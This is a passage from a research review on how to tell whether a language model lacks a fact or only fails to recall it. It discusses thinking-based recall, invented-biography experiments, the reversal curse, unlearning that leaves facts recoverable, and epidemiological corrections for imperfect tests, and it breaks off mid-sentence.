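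*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (2026) disabled the parameters that a model used for a fact in one type of task, compared the effect on other tasks, and concluded that models store many facts separately for different tasks. This challenges another assumption of the lost-key metaphor, that a model stores each fact once and uses the same copy for every question. If the conclusion is right, a model that completes a Wikipedia sentence has the fact in a form suited to completing sentences, but may lack the form needed to answer a reverse question. Its failure on the reverse question would then be partly a failure of storage, even though the fact is somewhere in the model.

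### Recall through thinking

Thinking helped most where recall without it was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of encoded facts by 20 points for rare facts and 11 for popular ones. It raised GPT-5's by 19 points for reverse questions and 12 for direct ones. In models trained to think before answering, it recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that the models could not recall without it.

Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Thinking might make the answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up by chance more often. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. For example, it could reason that Oasis came from Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a Manchester club for new bands, and conclude that the band first played there. Or thinking might help the model retrieve the fact itself.

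In the models trained to think, thinking increased both the share of questions they answered correctly at least once and the share they answered correctly nearly every time. Random variation would not make a model more consistent, so more varied answers cannot be the main reason for the improvement. By contrast, the larger Gemma 3 models, which think only when prompted, got more questions right at least once but fewer right consistently.

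Inference is harder to exclude. Thinking recovered fewer than 20% of the facts that a model did not encode, which fits the view that thinking retrieves stored facts. But Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a model that lacks a fact may also lack the related facts needed to infer it. The lower rate still gives a rough estimate of how often thinking produces a correct answer when the fact is not stored. For GPT-5, thinking recovered 64% of the encoded facts that the model had not directly known and 17% of the facts it had not encoded. If inference and guessing succeeded 17% of the time in both groups, retrieval would still account for at least 47% of the encoded facts that were not directly known. This estimate is loose because the 17% comes from only about 100 facts.

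In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) examined how thinking helps Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B answer two sets of 1,000 questions. The sets were SimpleQA Verified, a corrected part of SimpleQA, and EntityQuestions, which used simple templates for four relations. They drew up to 100 answers to each question and calculated the chance that at least one of k answers would be correct. Thinking raised this chance for all three models on both sets, and in some cases nearly doubled it. The benefit was no larger for questions that needed several steps, so thinking does not seem to help mainly by breaking a problem into parts.

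With 100 attempts, some of the added successes are probably guesses, especially when the answer is a year. The controlled experiments with Gemini 2.5 Flash are stronger evidence, because they replaced the model's thinking with other text and also measured accuracy on a single attempt.

In the first experiment, Gekhman and colleagues replaced the model's thinking with "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Although this filler contains no information about any answer, accuracy rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. A single copy of the sentence helped less than the repeated version, so the gain did not come only from switching the model into its thinking mode. They propose that the extra tokens give the model more computation to find the fact. On SimpleQA Verified, performance peaked at about 2,000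 tokens of filler and then declined.

The result with meaningless filler may be the study's most useful evidence about storage because filler, unlike a passage or a list of related facts, cannot supply clues. When adding it reliably produces a correct answer, the information has to come from the model or the question.

Filler never matched real thinking over many attempts, so the content of the thinking matters too. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model recalled while thinking, removed statements that gave the answer, and gave the model the rest as a list. The list helped more than filler of the same length, even with thinking switched off. The researchers call this effect factual priming, by analogy with how one idea brings related ones to mind in people.

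In their example, the model was asked to name the tenth king of Nepal. Without thinking, it answered Jitari Malla. While thinking, it listed the kings in order and reached the correct name, Birendra. It also answered correctly when given the list of earlier kings with the statement about the tenth removed. The removal step cut only mentions of an answer that were explicitly tied to the question, so the name could sometimes have remained elsewhere in the list. A list of nine kings also rules out nine wrong answers, so some of the effect may come from elimination, although the model still had to get the correct name from somewhere.

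Priming can also mislead the model. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was correct 71% of the time when every fact the model had recalled was true, and 32% when at least one was false. Much of that difference arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller difference remained when Gekhman and colleagues compared answers to the same question.

These mechanisms suggest another explanation for the results of WikiProfile's passage tasks. A Wikipedia passage may help partly by priming, because it is full of true statements about the subject. Thinking may help because the model writes a similar passage. Either could help the model recall a stored fact without recreating the text it learned the fact from.

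A model that fails to recall a fact even with thinking may still have it. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained to reason don't reason in the way that works best for recalling facts. Telling them to think step by step improved their recall, though they don't need this instruction for mathematics, and further training can improve recall more. Better thinking might therefore eliminate some of WikiProfile's remaining recall failures.

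### Facts that models almost never produce

*Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, by Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), is much more pessimistic. They tested five open models on 791,060 facts from Arabic Wikipedia, mostly about Arab culture, asking about each fact once in Arabic and once in English. The models failed on 67% to 93% of the facts, depending on model and language. Aijaz and colleagues argue that the facts are missing and that thinking about them is mostly a waste.

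The two studies differ in almost everything that could affect the result:

| | *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* | *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private* |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 2,150, chosen as likely to be stored | 791,060, chosen as a hard case |
| Models | 13, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro | Five open models, 8 to 120 billion parameters |
| Prompts | Two tasks with the source passage, four questions without it | One question in each language |
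| Rule | More than half of the graded answers correct | "Known" from 75% correct, "unknown" below 25% |
| Grading | A language model | String matching against lists of accepted names |

Only the first study tests storage separately. The second labels a fact "unknown" if a model answers one question about it correctly at most once in eight attempts, which is a failure to extract the fact. Models had given one correct answer for between 2% and 9% of the "unknown" facts. When Aijaz and colleagues repeated the test on about 5,000 facts with one model, 98.9% of the "unknown" labels stayed the same. This shows that chance has little effect on the labels, but repeating the same question cannot show whether a different question would recover the fact.

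Their own data include a second question about each fact, in the other language. The largest model, gpt-oss-120B, failed on 75.2% of the facts in Arabic and 67.2% in English, so at least 8% of the facts, or about 63,000, were "unknown" in Arabic but not in English. Some of the correct English answers may be guesses, and the English questions, which are not translations, may contain better clues. Even so, that is a large number of facts to call missing based on the Arabic question alone.

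The grading also somewhat overstates the failures. When other language models checked samples of the answers, they found errors in 5% to 13% of the grades, mostly correct answers that the string matching had rejected. Aijaz and colleagues therefore accept that the shares of facts they classify as unknown are upper bounds.

They also point out that the models fail on much the same facts. For pairs of models from different families, 75–91% of the facts unknown to at least one model were unknown to both. For known facts, the figure was only 16–61%. Much of this difference comes from the sizes of the sets, because two models that each fail on 90% of the facts must share most of their failures. The unknown sets overlapped at most 1.6 times as much as expected by chance, and the known sets at least five times as much. A shared gap in the training data would explain the shared failures, but so would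 facts that appear once or twice in every model's data and are hard for all of them to recall.

Thinking made little difference in absolute terms. With it, the share of facts that Gemma 4 12B knew rose from 6.5% to 9.0% in Arabic and from 10.0% to 11.7% in English. Raising the setting that controls how long gpt-oss-120B thinks from low to high produced about 20 times as much thinking and increased the known share in Arabic from 11.5% to 16.1%. At the high setting, nearly half of the attempts ran out of tokens before the model had finished thinking, so the 16.1% figure is unreliable.

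Aijaz and colleagues calculate that at least 98.8% of the thinking tokens used on unknown facts came before a wrong answer. Much of this is true by definition, because they labelled the facts after the model had done its thinking, and "unknown" meant that thinking had failed.

How small the benefit of thinking looks depends on the comparison. Relative to what each model knew before thinking, Gemma 4 12B gained 38% in Arabic, about the same as GPT-5's 36% on WikiProfile. But thinking recovered only about 3% of the facts Gemma had not known, compared with 58% for GPT-5.

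With thinking, Gemma 3 12B, an older model of the same size, recovered 18% of the WikiProfile facts that it encoded but did not directly know, and 2.5% of those it did not encode. Gemma 4's 3% is much closer to the second figure, which suggests that Gemma 4 lacks most of the Arabic facts. This inference is tentative because in many of WikiProfile's recall failures, the model can already answer in one direction, and those facts should be easier to recover than facts it has never produced.

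The two studies can therefore both be broadly right about the facts they tested. Large commercial models seem to store nearly all of a set of fairly prominent Wikipedia facts, and smaller open models probably lack most of a much more obscure set. A direct comparison would not be difficult to run, because Aijaz and colleagues recorded the sentence that supports each answer. An experimenter could give the models the Arabic article up to the answer and count how many of the "unknown" facts they complete.

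## Experiments in which the training facts are known

When Gemma 4 fails a question drawn from Arabic Wikipedia, outsiders cannot check how often its training text stated the fact, or in what words. The model may never have seen the fact, may have seen it without storing it, or may have stored it but be unable to retrieve it when asked that question. Researchers can rule out the first explanation by training a model on invented facts. This also keeps them from mistaking a memorized answer for knowledge the model learned from other text. A model trained on the internet may say where Abraham Lincoln was born only because it has seen that exact question with its answer, but the internet contains no questions about people the researchers have just invented.

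### One hundred thousand invented people

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and gave each a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a city of work. They drew the first five independently at random, so knowing a person's university doesn't help predict the employer. The city of work is where the employer has its headquarters.

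In the basic version of the data, each person has one biography of six sentences, always in the same order. Anya Briar Forger's biography starts with her birth date, October 2, 1996, and mentions her "professional role at Meta Platforms" in the fifth sentence. A program picks the wording of each sentence from about 50 templates.

Allen-Zhu and Li first trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on 540 passes through the biographies. They then trained it on six questions about each person in half of the group, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?", and tested it on the same six questions about the other half. Only an exact match counted as correct. The model had been trained on the biographies of the people in the test and had learned the form of the questions, but it had never seen a question about those people.

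The model predicted the first token of the attributes in the biographies more than 99% of the time, yet it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the held-out people. It did best on birth dates (33%), which always came right after the name. The other five attributes averaged about 5%, and some of those correct answers must be guesses, since always answering "New York" would get the work city right about 14% of the time. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes, also failed under every setting that Allen-Zhu and Li tried for the question training. It had nearly 7,000 parameters for each person, so a lack of capacity cannot explain the failure.

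Accuracy depended heavily on how the biographies presented the facts. The table gives the smaller model's accuracy on held-out people for each version of the biographies, all of which contained the same facts.

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, in the fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five shuffled versions of the same sentences | 70% |
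| Five different wordings, in the fixed order | 41% |
| Five different wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

A single shuffle made things worse, presumably because the birth date no longer followed the name directly. Replacing "he", "she" and "they" with the person's full name helped.

Two further experiments kept the tested people's biographies the same and changed only the other training data. In the first, Allen-Zhu and Li mixed the questions about half of the people into the initial training instead of saving them for later. Accuracy on the other half rose to 86.6%, although each person still had a single biography in the fixed order. In the second, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five reworded and shuffled biographies each, and used training questions about this group only. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books did not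 have this effect. Whether a model can answer a question about a fact in its training data therefore depends partly on training text unrelated to that fact.

### Where the employer becomes readable

To find out what the rewording had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained linear probes on the last layer's hidden states while the model read a biography. They applied the probes just before each of the six attributes and tested how early the probes could predict the attributes still to come.

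When the model was trained on one fixed biography per person, the probe for the employer scored between 1% and 3% at the earlier positions and 99.5% just before the employer's name. Always guessing the most common employer would score 1.5%. When the model was trained on five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe scored 99.9% at the first position, which comes after the person's name but before any of the attributes.

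In the fixed order, the model predicts the employer only after it has read the birth date, birth city, university and subject. It can therefore learn that someone born on October 2, 1996 who studied at MIT works at Meta, without linking Meta to the name alone. A question that contains only the name then leaves out most of the information the model relies on. Shuffling the sentences sometimes puts the employer first, so the model has to predict it from the name alone. Another version of the data supports this explanation. Its six sentences were grouped into three pairs, and the pairs were shuffled but the order within each was fixed, so the birth date always came before the birth city. The probe predicted the city much better once the model had read the date.

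A second probe received only the person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked the model's accuracy on questions across versions of the data, so answering the questions seems to depend on the link between name and attribute.

These probes read only the last layer, which mostly prepares the next word, so a low score does not rule out that an earlier layer represented the employer at that moment. Allen-Zhu and Li also let some probes make small changes to the attention layers, but this did not improve the scores much. Their stronger claim, that no amount of later training could extract the facts, is still based on a finite number of failed attempts.

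After comparable training, a model like BERT, which reads the words on both sides of a blank, answered questions well only when the answer was a single word or several independent ones, such as a month, day and year. If training hides "WA" in "Bellevue, WA", the model can fill it in from "Bellevue" without linking either to the person. LAMA accepts only single-token answers, so it may have favoured the kind of fact that BERT is best at giving.

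### Memorised facts and reachable facts

Allen-Zhu and Li distinguish between memorised and extractable facts, which an ordinary recall test cannot separate. A model has memorised a fact if it can produce it when given the words that preceded it in training. A fact about a person is extractable if the model can answer a question about it after learning to answer questions about other people. When each person had a single fixed biography, the model memorised nearly all the facts but could extract less than a tenth of them.

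This is a counterexample to the inference that a model lacks a fact if we fail to extract it. It also avoids a weakness of the passage tasks in WikiProfile, where a Wikipedia passage might help the model guess the answer. Because the attributes are independent, the text before Anya's employer gives no clue to it, and a random choice among the 263 companies would almost always be wrong. When the model writes "Meta Platforms" there, the information must come from its parameters.

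Someone could object that the model has memorised a string of words and not a fact about Anya. A user who has only her name can't get her employer from the model, whether it is missing from the parameters or stored but unreachable. But the two conditions call for different remedies, and a test that treats an unreachable employer as missing is wrong about what the parameters contain.

The distinction also affects how researchers measure learning. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses the same kind of biographies and measures knowledge by how well a model predicts the attributes inside them. On Allen-Zhu and Li's basic data, a model would have scored almost perfectly on a measure like this while failing to answer questions about the biographies.

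### The reversal curse

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested a narrower change by training models on statements of the form "A is B" and asking for A given B. One invented fact was that Daphne Barrington directed *A Journey Through Time*. A model that had learned it should be able to say who directed the film.

They gave one set of 30 invented people sentences in which the name came first, and another 30 sentences in which the description came first. Each fact appeared in 30 paraphrases that kept the order. A third set appeared in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that such statements can be turned around. The researchers then trained already capable GPT-3 models on all of these sentences and tested them with new wordings. The largest, with 175 billion parameters, gave these exact matches:

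| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

Part of the gap between 50.0% and 96.7% comes from the scoring, because a name is easier to reproduce exactly than a description.

An exact match could hide a correct name in second place, as it hid Florence in the LAMA example. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the log probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a random name from the training set. They did this for four sizes of GPT-3, with three training runs each, and found no significant difference in any of the 12 runs. Each run had only 30 pairs of names, so a small advantage for the correct name could have escaped the tests. The averages make that unlikely, since the correct name scored slightly lower than the random one in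 11 of the 12 runs. (The runs shared the same facts, so they do not amount to 12 independent results.)

Using larger models, more data or different training settings did not fix the failure to infer "B is A" after training on "A is B". But models can easily make this inference when "A is B" is in the prompt, so they do not lack the logic.

The evidence from real facts is weaker. When Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name a parent of a celebrity, it succeeded in 79% of cases. They then took the 1,573 resulting pairs and asked for the child of each parent, and it succeeded for only 33%, even with ten attempts per question. It could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not her son. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the order in which these names appeared in GPT-4's training text. OpenAI may also have trained the model to avoid questions about private individuals, but Llama models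 without such training also did better on parents than on children.

*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that "B is A" is not always a valid inverse of "A is B". A person has one mother, but she may have several children, so a question asking for her child may have more than one correct answer. Berglund and colleagues' invented descriptions avoid this problem because each was meant to fit only one person.

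### When options help and when they hurt

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2024) repeated the training with six chat models and added multiple-choice questions. After name-first training, the models scored only 0.3% to 3.9% on open questions that gave the description and asked for the name. When the same questions came with four names to choose from, the models chose correctly 65% to 78% of the time. The wrong options were other invented people from the same training set, so the models could not find the answer simply by picking the most familiar name.

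Lin and colleagues conclude that models can generalise to the reverse direction when both parts of the fact are in the prompt. A simpler explanation is that the options let the model use the forward direction, by starting from each name and checking whether the description follows. When Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down a relevant fact before choosing, the models began the fact with a name in 82% to 97% of these cases.

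An experimenter could use the same idea as a scoring rule. Given a list of candidate names, the rule would be:

answer = the name n that gives the highest P(description | n)

GPT-3 had reproduced half of the descriptions exactly when given the names, so this rule should recover at least about half of the reversed facts. Berglund and colleagues instead scored P(name | description) and found no trace of the same facts. Their result is good evidence that the description did not prompt the model to give the name, but the model still contained the association. The same caution applies to larger models that recognise reverse facts among four options.

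After description-first training, the models answered open questions with the right name 85% to 94% of the time, but picked it from four options only 22% to 31% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names, which doesn't help when training has linked the facts only from description to name. One model, for example, matched the description of an underwater symphony's composer to Xavier Pendleton instead of Uriah Hawthorne. Multiple choice would have missed nearly all of the facts here, although it is usually the more lenient test.

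### Why the reverse direction fails

Berglund and colleagues sketch an explanation. When a model learns to predict B after A, training may change its representation of A to include information about B. That step doesn't reward the model for predicting A from B, so its representation of B may not change.

Mathematical work on simplified networks supports this account. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics* (2024) attributes the failure to asymmetric weights, which can grow strong from A to B while staying weak from B to A. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves, under its assumptions, that training only on the forward direction leaves the part of the weight matrix needed for the reverse at zero, so the correct answer has no advantage over the alternatives. Because both papers analyze simplified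 networks, and the first mostly considers three-token sequences, neither shows that the reverse link is missing from a large model trained on the same fact in many different sentences.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) conjectures another cause. A model may represent the same person differently as the subject of a sentence and as the word to be predicted, so what it learns about one representation does not carry over to the other. The paper's proposed remedies depend on telling the model where the concepts are.

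Changing the training can remove much of the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, which has a different training objective from Llama, reached about 80% accuracy on a reversed task, while Llama scored 0%. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on text in both directions, keeping names intact, and the models did much better on reversed questions.

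A model that can answer questions about a fact in both directions may still store each direction separately. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) found that models learned to reverse facts only when training explicitly required them to predict the first entity. Their probes and measurements of hidden states are consistent with separate entries for the two directions. If they are right, a model that fails a reverse question may lack the reverse entry, as with facts that models store separately for different tasks, but may still have the forward one.

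### Facts traced through Wikipedia

Using invented facts gives the experimenter more control but makes the experiment less realistic. Researchers can instead train on real text and keep track of what it contains. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models with up to a billion parameters on English Wikipedia and marked where each passage mentions a person, place or other entity. Searching for names alone would miss many mentions. In an article about the quarterback Josh Allen, for example, "the team" refers to the Buffalo Bills, and "Buffalo" can mean either the Bills or the city. The annotations distinguish these cases and link each mention to a Wikidata entry.

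The researchers can therefore count how many training passages mention both the subject and the answer of a question. This count predicted accuracy on PopQA better than the popularity of either the subject or the answer did. This fits the earlier finding that such counts predict how linearly a fact is encoded. The models correctly answered 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all the questions. Larger models did better when at least 100 passages mentioned both, but hardly better when fewer did.

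With this record, an experimenter can distinguish failures on facts that training never mentioned from failures on facts that it mentioned many times. But a passage can mention France and Paris without stating that Paris is the capital, so co-occurrence shows only that the model had an opportunity to learn the fact, which is less than the invented biographies guarantee.

The wording of real text also seems to matter. Among facts whose subject and answer appeared together in more than a thousand passages, a larger share of the passages named both explicitly ("Donald Trump" rather than "he" or "the 47th president") when the largest model got the fact right. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that full names help. It is only a correlation, and it did not appear among the rarest facts, because nearly all their mentions were explicit whether or not the model answered correctly.

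Gottesman and colleagues also tested the largest model every 20,000 training steps. It gained and lost facts throughout training, including some it had seen very often. They call a fact "forgotten" when the model answers correctly at one checkpoint and incorrectly at the next, so the term describes a change in measured recall. The model later recalled some of these facts again. It may have relearned them from the text it trained on in the meantime, or it may have stored them all along in a form that the prompt temporarily failed to elicit.

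### Facts that return after removal

Developers sometimes try to remove particular facts from a trained model for privacy or safety, a process called machine unlearning. They usually judge success by whether the model still gives the answers. According to *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (Peleg, Singh and colleagues, 2026), existing tests miss knowledge that resurfaces when a question is reworded or asked indirectly.

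Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a stricter definition. Let Y be the correct answer to a question, θ the model's original parameters and U(θ) its parameters after the attempted removal. The fact is gone if:

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

I is the mutual information, which is zero when the parameters don't help predict the answer. For example, if a model learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948 and has really lost this fact, its parameters should differ only by random variation in training from those of a model that learned 1949 and then lost that.

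Nobody can compute this quantity for a large model, so Deeb and Roger tested whether further training would restore facts that a model seemed to have lost. They took models that answered certain questions poorly after an attempt to remove the relevant facts, trained them on some of those facts, and tested them on the others. They had chosen the facts so that knowing one would not help with another. For facts from the original training, accuracy returned to at least 88% of that of a model that had not undergone removal, so most of the information had remained in the parameters.

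The 88% includes some correct guesses, because the tests were multiple choice. If accuracy had originally been 60% and recovered to 53%, the ratio would be 88%, but correcting both figures for a one-in-four chance of guessing correctly would lower it to 80%. A control supports the main conclusion, because a model that had never learned the invented birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same further training, so that training could not have taught it the answers.

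The birthdays also gave a less clear result. Deeb and Roger taught the models these facts in a short additional training stage, then tried to remove them. With two of the three removal methods, further training brought accuracy back to less than 35% of its earlier level, not far above guessing. The models may have lost these facts, or the further training may have failed to bring them out. Deeb and Roger acknowledge that their test cannot prove removal, since each fact might be hidden in a different place.

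A model that has never seen the facts provides a better comparison. In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared such a model with 398 models from which other researchers had tried to remove facts about invented authors. They applied the Jacobian lens to questions that referred to an author indirectly and no longer led the model to give the author's name. In 85% of the 398 models, the name appeared among the lens's top readings more often than in the reference model.

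Models with more of these traces tended to recover more facts after further training, but the traces were little better than chance at predicting which facts would return. Some models recovered almost nothing, so attempted removal does not always leave the facts recoverable. When Song and colleagues trained models to show fewer traces, the models did show fewer, but more facts returned afterwards. Finding few traces is therefore weak evidence that the facts are absent if someone has trained the model to show few.

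### From small models to large ones

Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment shows that a model can memorise a fact and be unable to answer a question about it. Their 9.7% is not an estimate of how often this happens in GPT-5, because their results show that the figure depends heavily on the rest of the training data. Large models' training data describe many well-known people in varied wording and include questions throughout, and these two conditions raised accuracy above 85% in the experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li report similar results with up to a billion parameters and 20 million people, so the effect is not limited to very small models, although these data are still artificial.

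The biographies are also unusually uniform. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes them as closely following templates and offers invented news-like documents as a more realistic alternative. The model was also trained on each biography hundreds of times, whereas a rare fact may appear only once or twice in ordinary training data. Rare facts are more likely to appear in only one wording or one order, which is why Golovneva and colleagues expect the reversal curse to persist even in models trained on trillions of tokens. But a large model may also not have stored a rare fact at all, which the hundreds of repetitions rule out in the biography experiments.

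Another limitation is that results for facts added to a finished model may not carry over to facts the model learned in its main training. The reversal experiments used large models, but they taught the invented facts in a short stage after the main training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) reports that models that process both images and text lose facts from the main training more slowly than facts from such a later stage. Deeb and Roger's results with birthdays suggest a similar difference.

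Researchers have also used small models to estimate how much knowledge a large one can store. Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), the series that includes the biography experiments, finds that models can store about two bits of knowledge per parameter. By extrapolation, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than English Wikipedia and textbooks contain together. A large model is therefore unlikely to lack a fact because it ran out of space, but this does not show that it learned the fact in training. By the same estimate, Gottesman and colleagues' largest models could store 2 billion bits.

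## Evidence that a fact is absent

A language model may have the capacity to store a fact but never have learned it. To argue that the model lacks the fact, an experimenter has to know how often the extraction method misses facts the model has. Doctors face the same problem when a patient tests negative, and epidemiologists have a standard correction for it. The correction also works for language models, but it depends on a number that is hard to measure for rare facts.

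### Extraction as an imperfect test

Suppose a model stores 700 of 1,000 tested facts. The extraction method succeeds on 75% of the stored facts, which is its sensitivity, and gives a false success on 5% of the others.

| | Method succeeds | Method fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model knows the fact | 525 | 175 | 700 |
| Model does not know the fact | 15 | 285 | 300 |
| Total | 540 | 460 | 1,000 |

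Measured recall is 54%. The method failed to extract 460 facts, but the model contains 175 of them, so a fact that the method fails to extract still has a 38% chance of being in the model.

As before, let κ be the share of facts that the model knows, s the sensitivity and g the rate of false successes. Then:

P(known | failure) = κ(1 − s) / [κ(1 − s) + (1 − κ)(1 − g)]

Subtracting this from one gives the negative predictive value, which *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* defines as the chance that a subject who tests negative does not have the disease.

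The result depends heavily on κ, the share of facts of that kind that the model knows. With the same method, a failure leaves an 83% chance that the model knows the fact if κ is 95%, but only a 3% chance if κ is 10%. A failed question is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a prominent Wikipedia fact, and could be strong evidence that it lacks a very obscure one. But to draw the second conclusion, an experimenter must already have good reason to think that the model lacks most obscure facts, which is usually the point in dispute.

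### Correcting measured recall

The earlier formula for measured recall, r = κs + (1 − κ)g, also leads to a corrected estimate of κ. Subtracting g from both sides gives r − g = κ(s − g), so:

κ = (r − g) / (s − g)

In the example, this gives (0.54 − 0.05) / (0.75 − 0.05) = 0.49 / 0.70 = 70%, which is the true value. The earlier correction for guessing is the special case where s = 1. Here it would give 52%, which is a valid lower bound but well below the true value.

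Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade answers. In that setting, sensitivity is the chance that the judge accepts a correct answer. An extraction method can also miss a fact when the judge is perfect, because the model may have the fact but not give it as an answer.

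The estimate is only as precise as the measurements of s and g. If n is the number of tested facts, and the experimenter measures s on m₁ known facts and g on m₀ unknown ones, the variance of the estimate is approximately:

[r(1 − r)/n + κ²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − κ)²g(1 − g)/m₀] / (s − g)²

With 1,000 tested facts and 100 calibration facts of each type, the 95% interval is about 60% to 80%. Roughly three quarters of the variance comes from the 100 known facts, so testing a million more facts of unknown status would hardly narrow the interval.

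False successes matter most when measured recall is low. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV. Correcting for misclassification lowered the estimate to 2.4%, but its standard error was 3.7 percentage points, largely because the calibration data included only 32 people without HIV. A score of 5% on obscure facts would be just as hard to interpret with such a small control.

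The formula also becomes unstable when sensitivity barely exceeds the false-success rate, as *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) points out. LLaMA2 accepted 44.2% of true statements and 36.5% of counterfactual ones when acceptance under any wording counted. The corrected estimate would be 57% if the method's sensitivity were 50%, but 91% if it were 45%.

The formula cannot correct a measured recall of zero. With r = 0, the numerator is −g, so the result is zero or less for any test that does better than chance. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automatic checker that reported no defects in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23. The formula would also have given zero or less for BERT's score of zero on citizenship, although the real problem was a template with a sensitivity near zero.

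*Catching One in Five* also warns against measuring sensitivity, s, in different units from the rate it is used to correct. If a fact counts as recovered when any of ten prompts succeeds, s must be the share of known facts that at least one of the ten recovers, because the sensitivity of a single prompt would be too low.

### Why sensitivity is hard to know

Measuring a method's sensitivity requires a set of facts that the model knows, and the experimenter has to identify them without using that method. Experimenters usually choose facts that the model states correctly under some other prompt. These tend to be easy facts, on which almost any method does well.

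*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* tested models on the facts in WikiProfile. For each model, there were fewer than 0.5% of the facts where it failed both passage tasks but passed all four questions without thinking. GPT-5 passed all four questions for more than 60% of the facts, so the passage tasks detected over 99% of the facts it could recall this well. This high sensitivity applies to the facts that GPT-5 recalls most reliably. It is weak evidence about how often the passage tasks miss a stored fact that GPT-5 cannot recall.

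Correcting for sensitivity measured on popular facts can overstate how many rare facts a model lacks. In the same data, Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the rare facts and directly recalled 63.3% of those, so its measured recall on rare facts would be about 60%. Ignoring false successes, dividing that by its 84.6% sensitivity for popular facts gives an estimate that it encoded 71% of the rare facts. An experimenter would conclude that the model lacked 29% of them, when it had failed to encode only 5.5%.

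Overestimating sensitivity always lowers the estimate of κ. That estimate can still serve as a lower bound on what the model knows, but it overstates the share of facts that are absent.

Medical researchers have called this problem spectrum bias since 1978. Kendall, Denkinger and colleagues (2025), in *Whom tuberculosis tests detect and why it matters*, model a simple test that detects tuberculosis bacteria in the airways. It finds 33% of cases in the general population, 55% among people with a cough and 68% among people who seek care for their symptoms, who tend to carry more bacteria. In this last group, it finds 80% if the researchers count only the cases that a more sensitive molecular test can find. The molecular test also looks for bacteria in the airways, so it misses many of the same cases. Choosing "known" facts with one prompt and then testing a similar prompt on them likewise overstates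 the share of known facts that the second prompt can extract.

Kendall and colleagues therefore object to treating sensitivity as a coin toss with the same odds for every patient. A test has a threshold, and cases differ in how far above or below it they fall. Facts probably differ similarly. A model may state some facts in reply to almost any question about them, and others only when the prompt's wording is very close to that of its training text.

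### Ten failures under similar prompts

If ten prompts each had an independent 75% chance of recovering a known fact, all ten would fail about once in a million times (0.25¹⁰). But if they always succeeded or failed together, ten failures would be no stronger evidence than one, and the chance that the model knew the fact would still be 38%.

Variation in how hard facts are to recover is enough to bring the truth closer to the second case. Suppose that four fifths of the known facts are easy, with a 90% chance of recovery under each prompt, and one fifth are hard, with a 15% chance. The average sensitivity is still 75%. Almost none of the easy facts would fail all ten prompts, but about 20% of the hard ones would (0.85¹⁰), which is 4% of all known facts. If κ is 70% and the false success rate is 5% per prompt, a fact that fails all ten prompts has a 13% chance of being known. An eleventh failure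 lowers this only to 12%.

Kendall and colleagues give a real example of such dependence. Among people with confirmed tuberculosis, 42% had symptoms and 41% had bacteria visible under a microscope. If the two were independent, 17% of cases would have both, but in surveys 22% did. Checking for either sign therefore catches 61% of cases instead of the expected 66%.

All the prompts for a fact can also fail because they share a scoring rule. In a pilot for *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, the number of English facts counted as known rose from 6 to 30 out of 200 when the researchers accepted more names for each answer. Rephrasing the questions would not have fixed cases where the model was already giving a correct name that the scoring rule rejected.

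### A thousand samples without a success

Sampling the same question many times measures how often the model produces the answer. If the chance per sample is p, the chance of no success in n independent samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with n failures:

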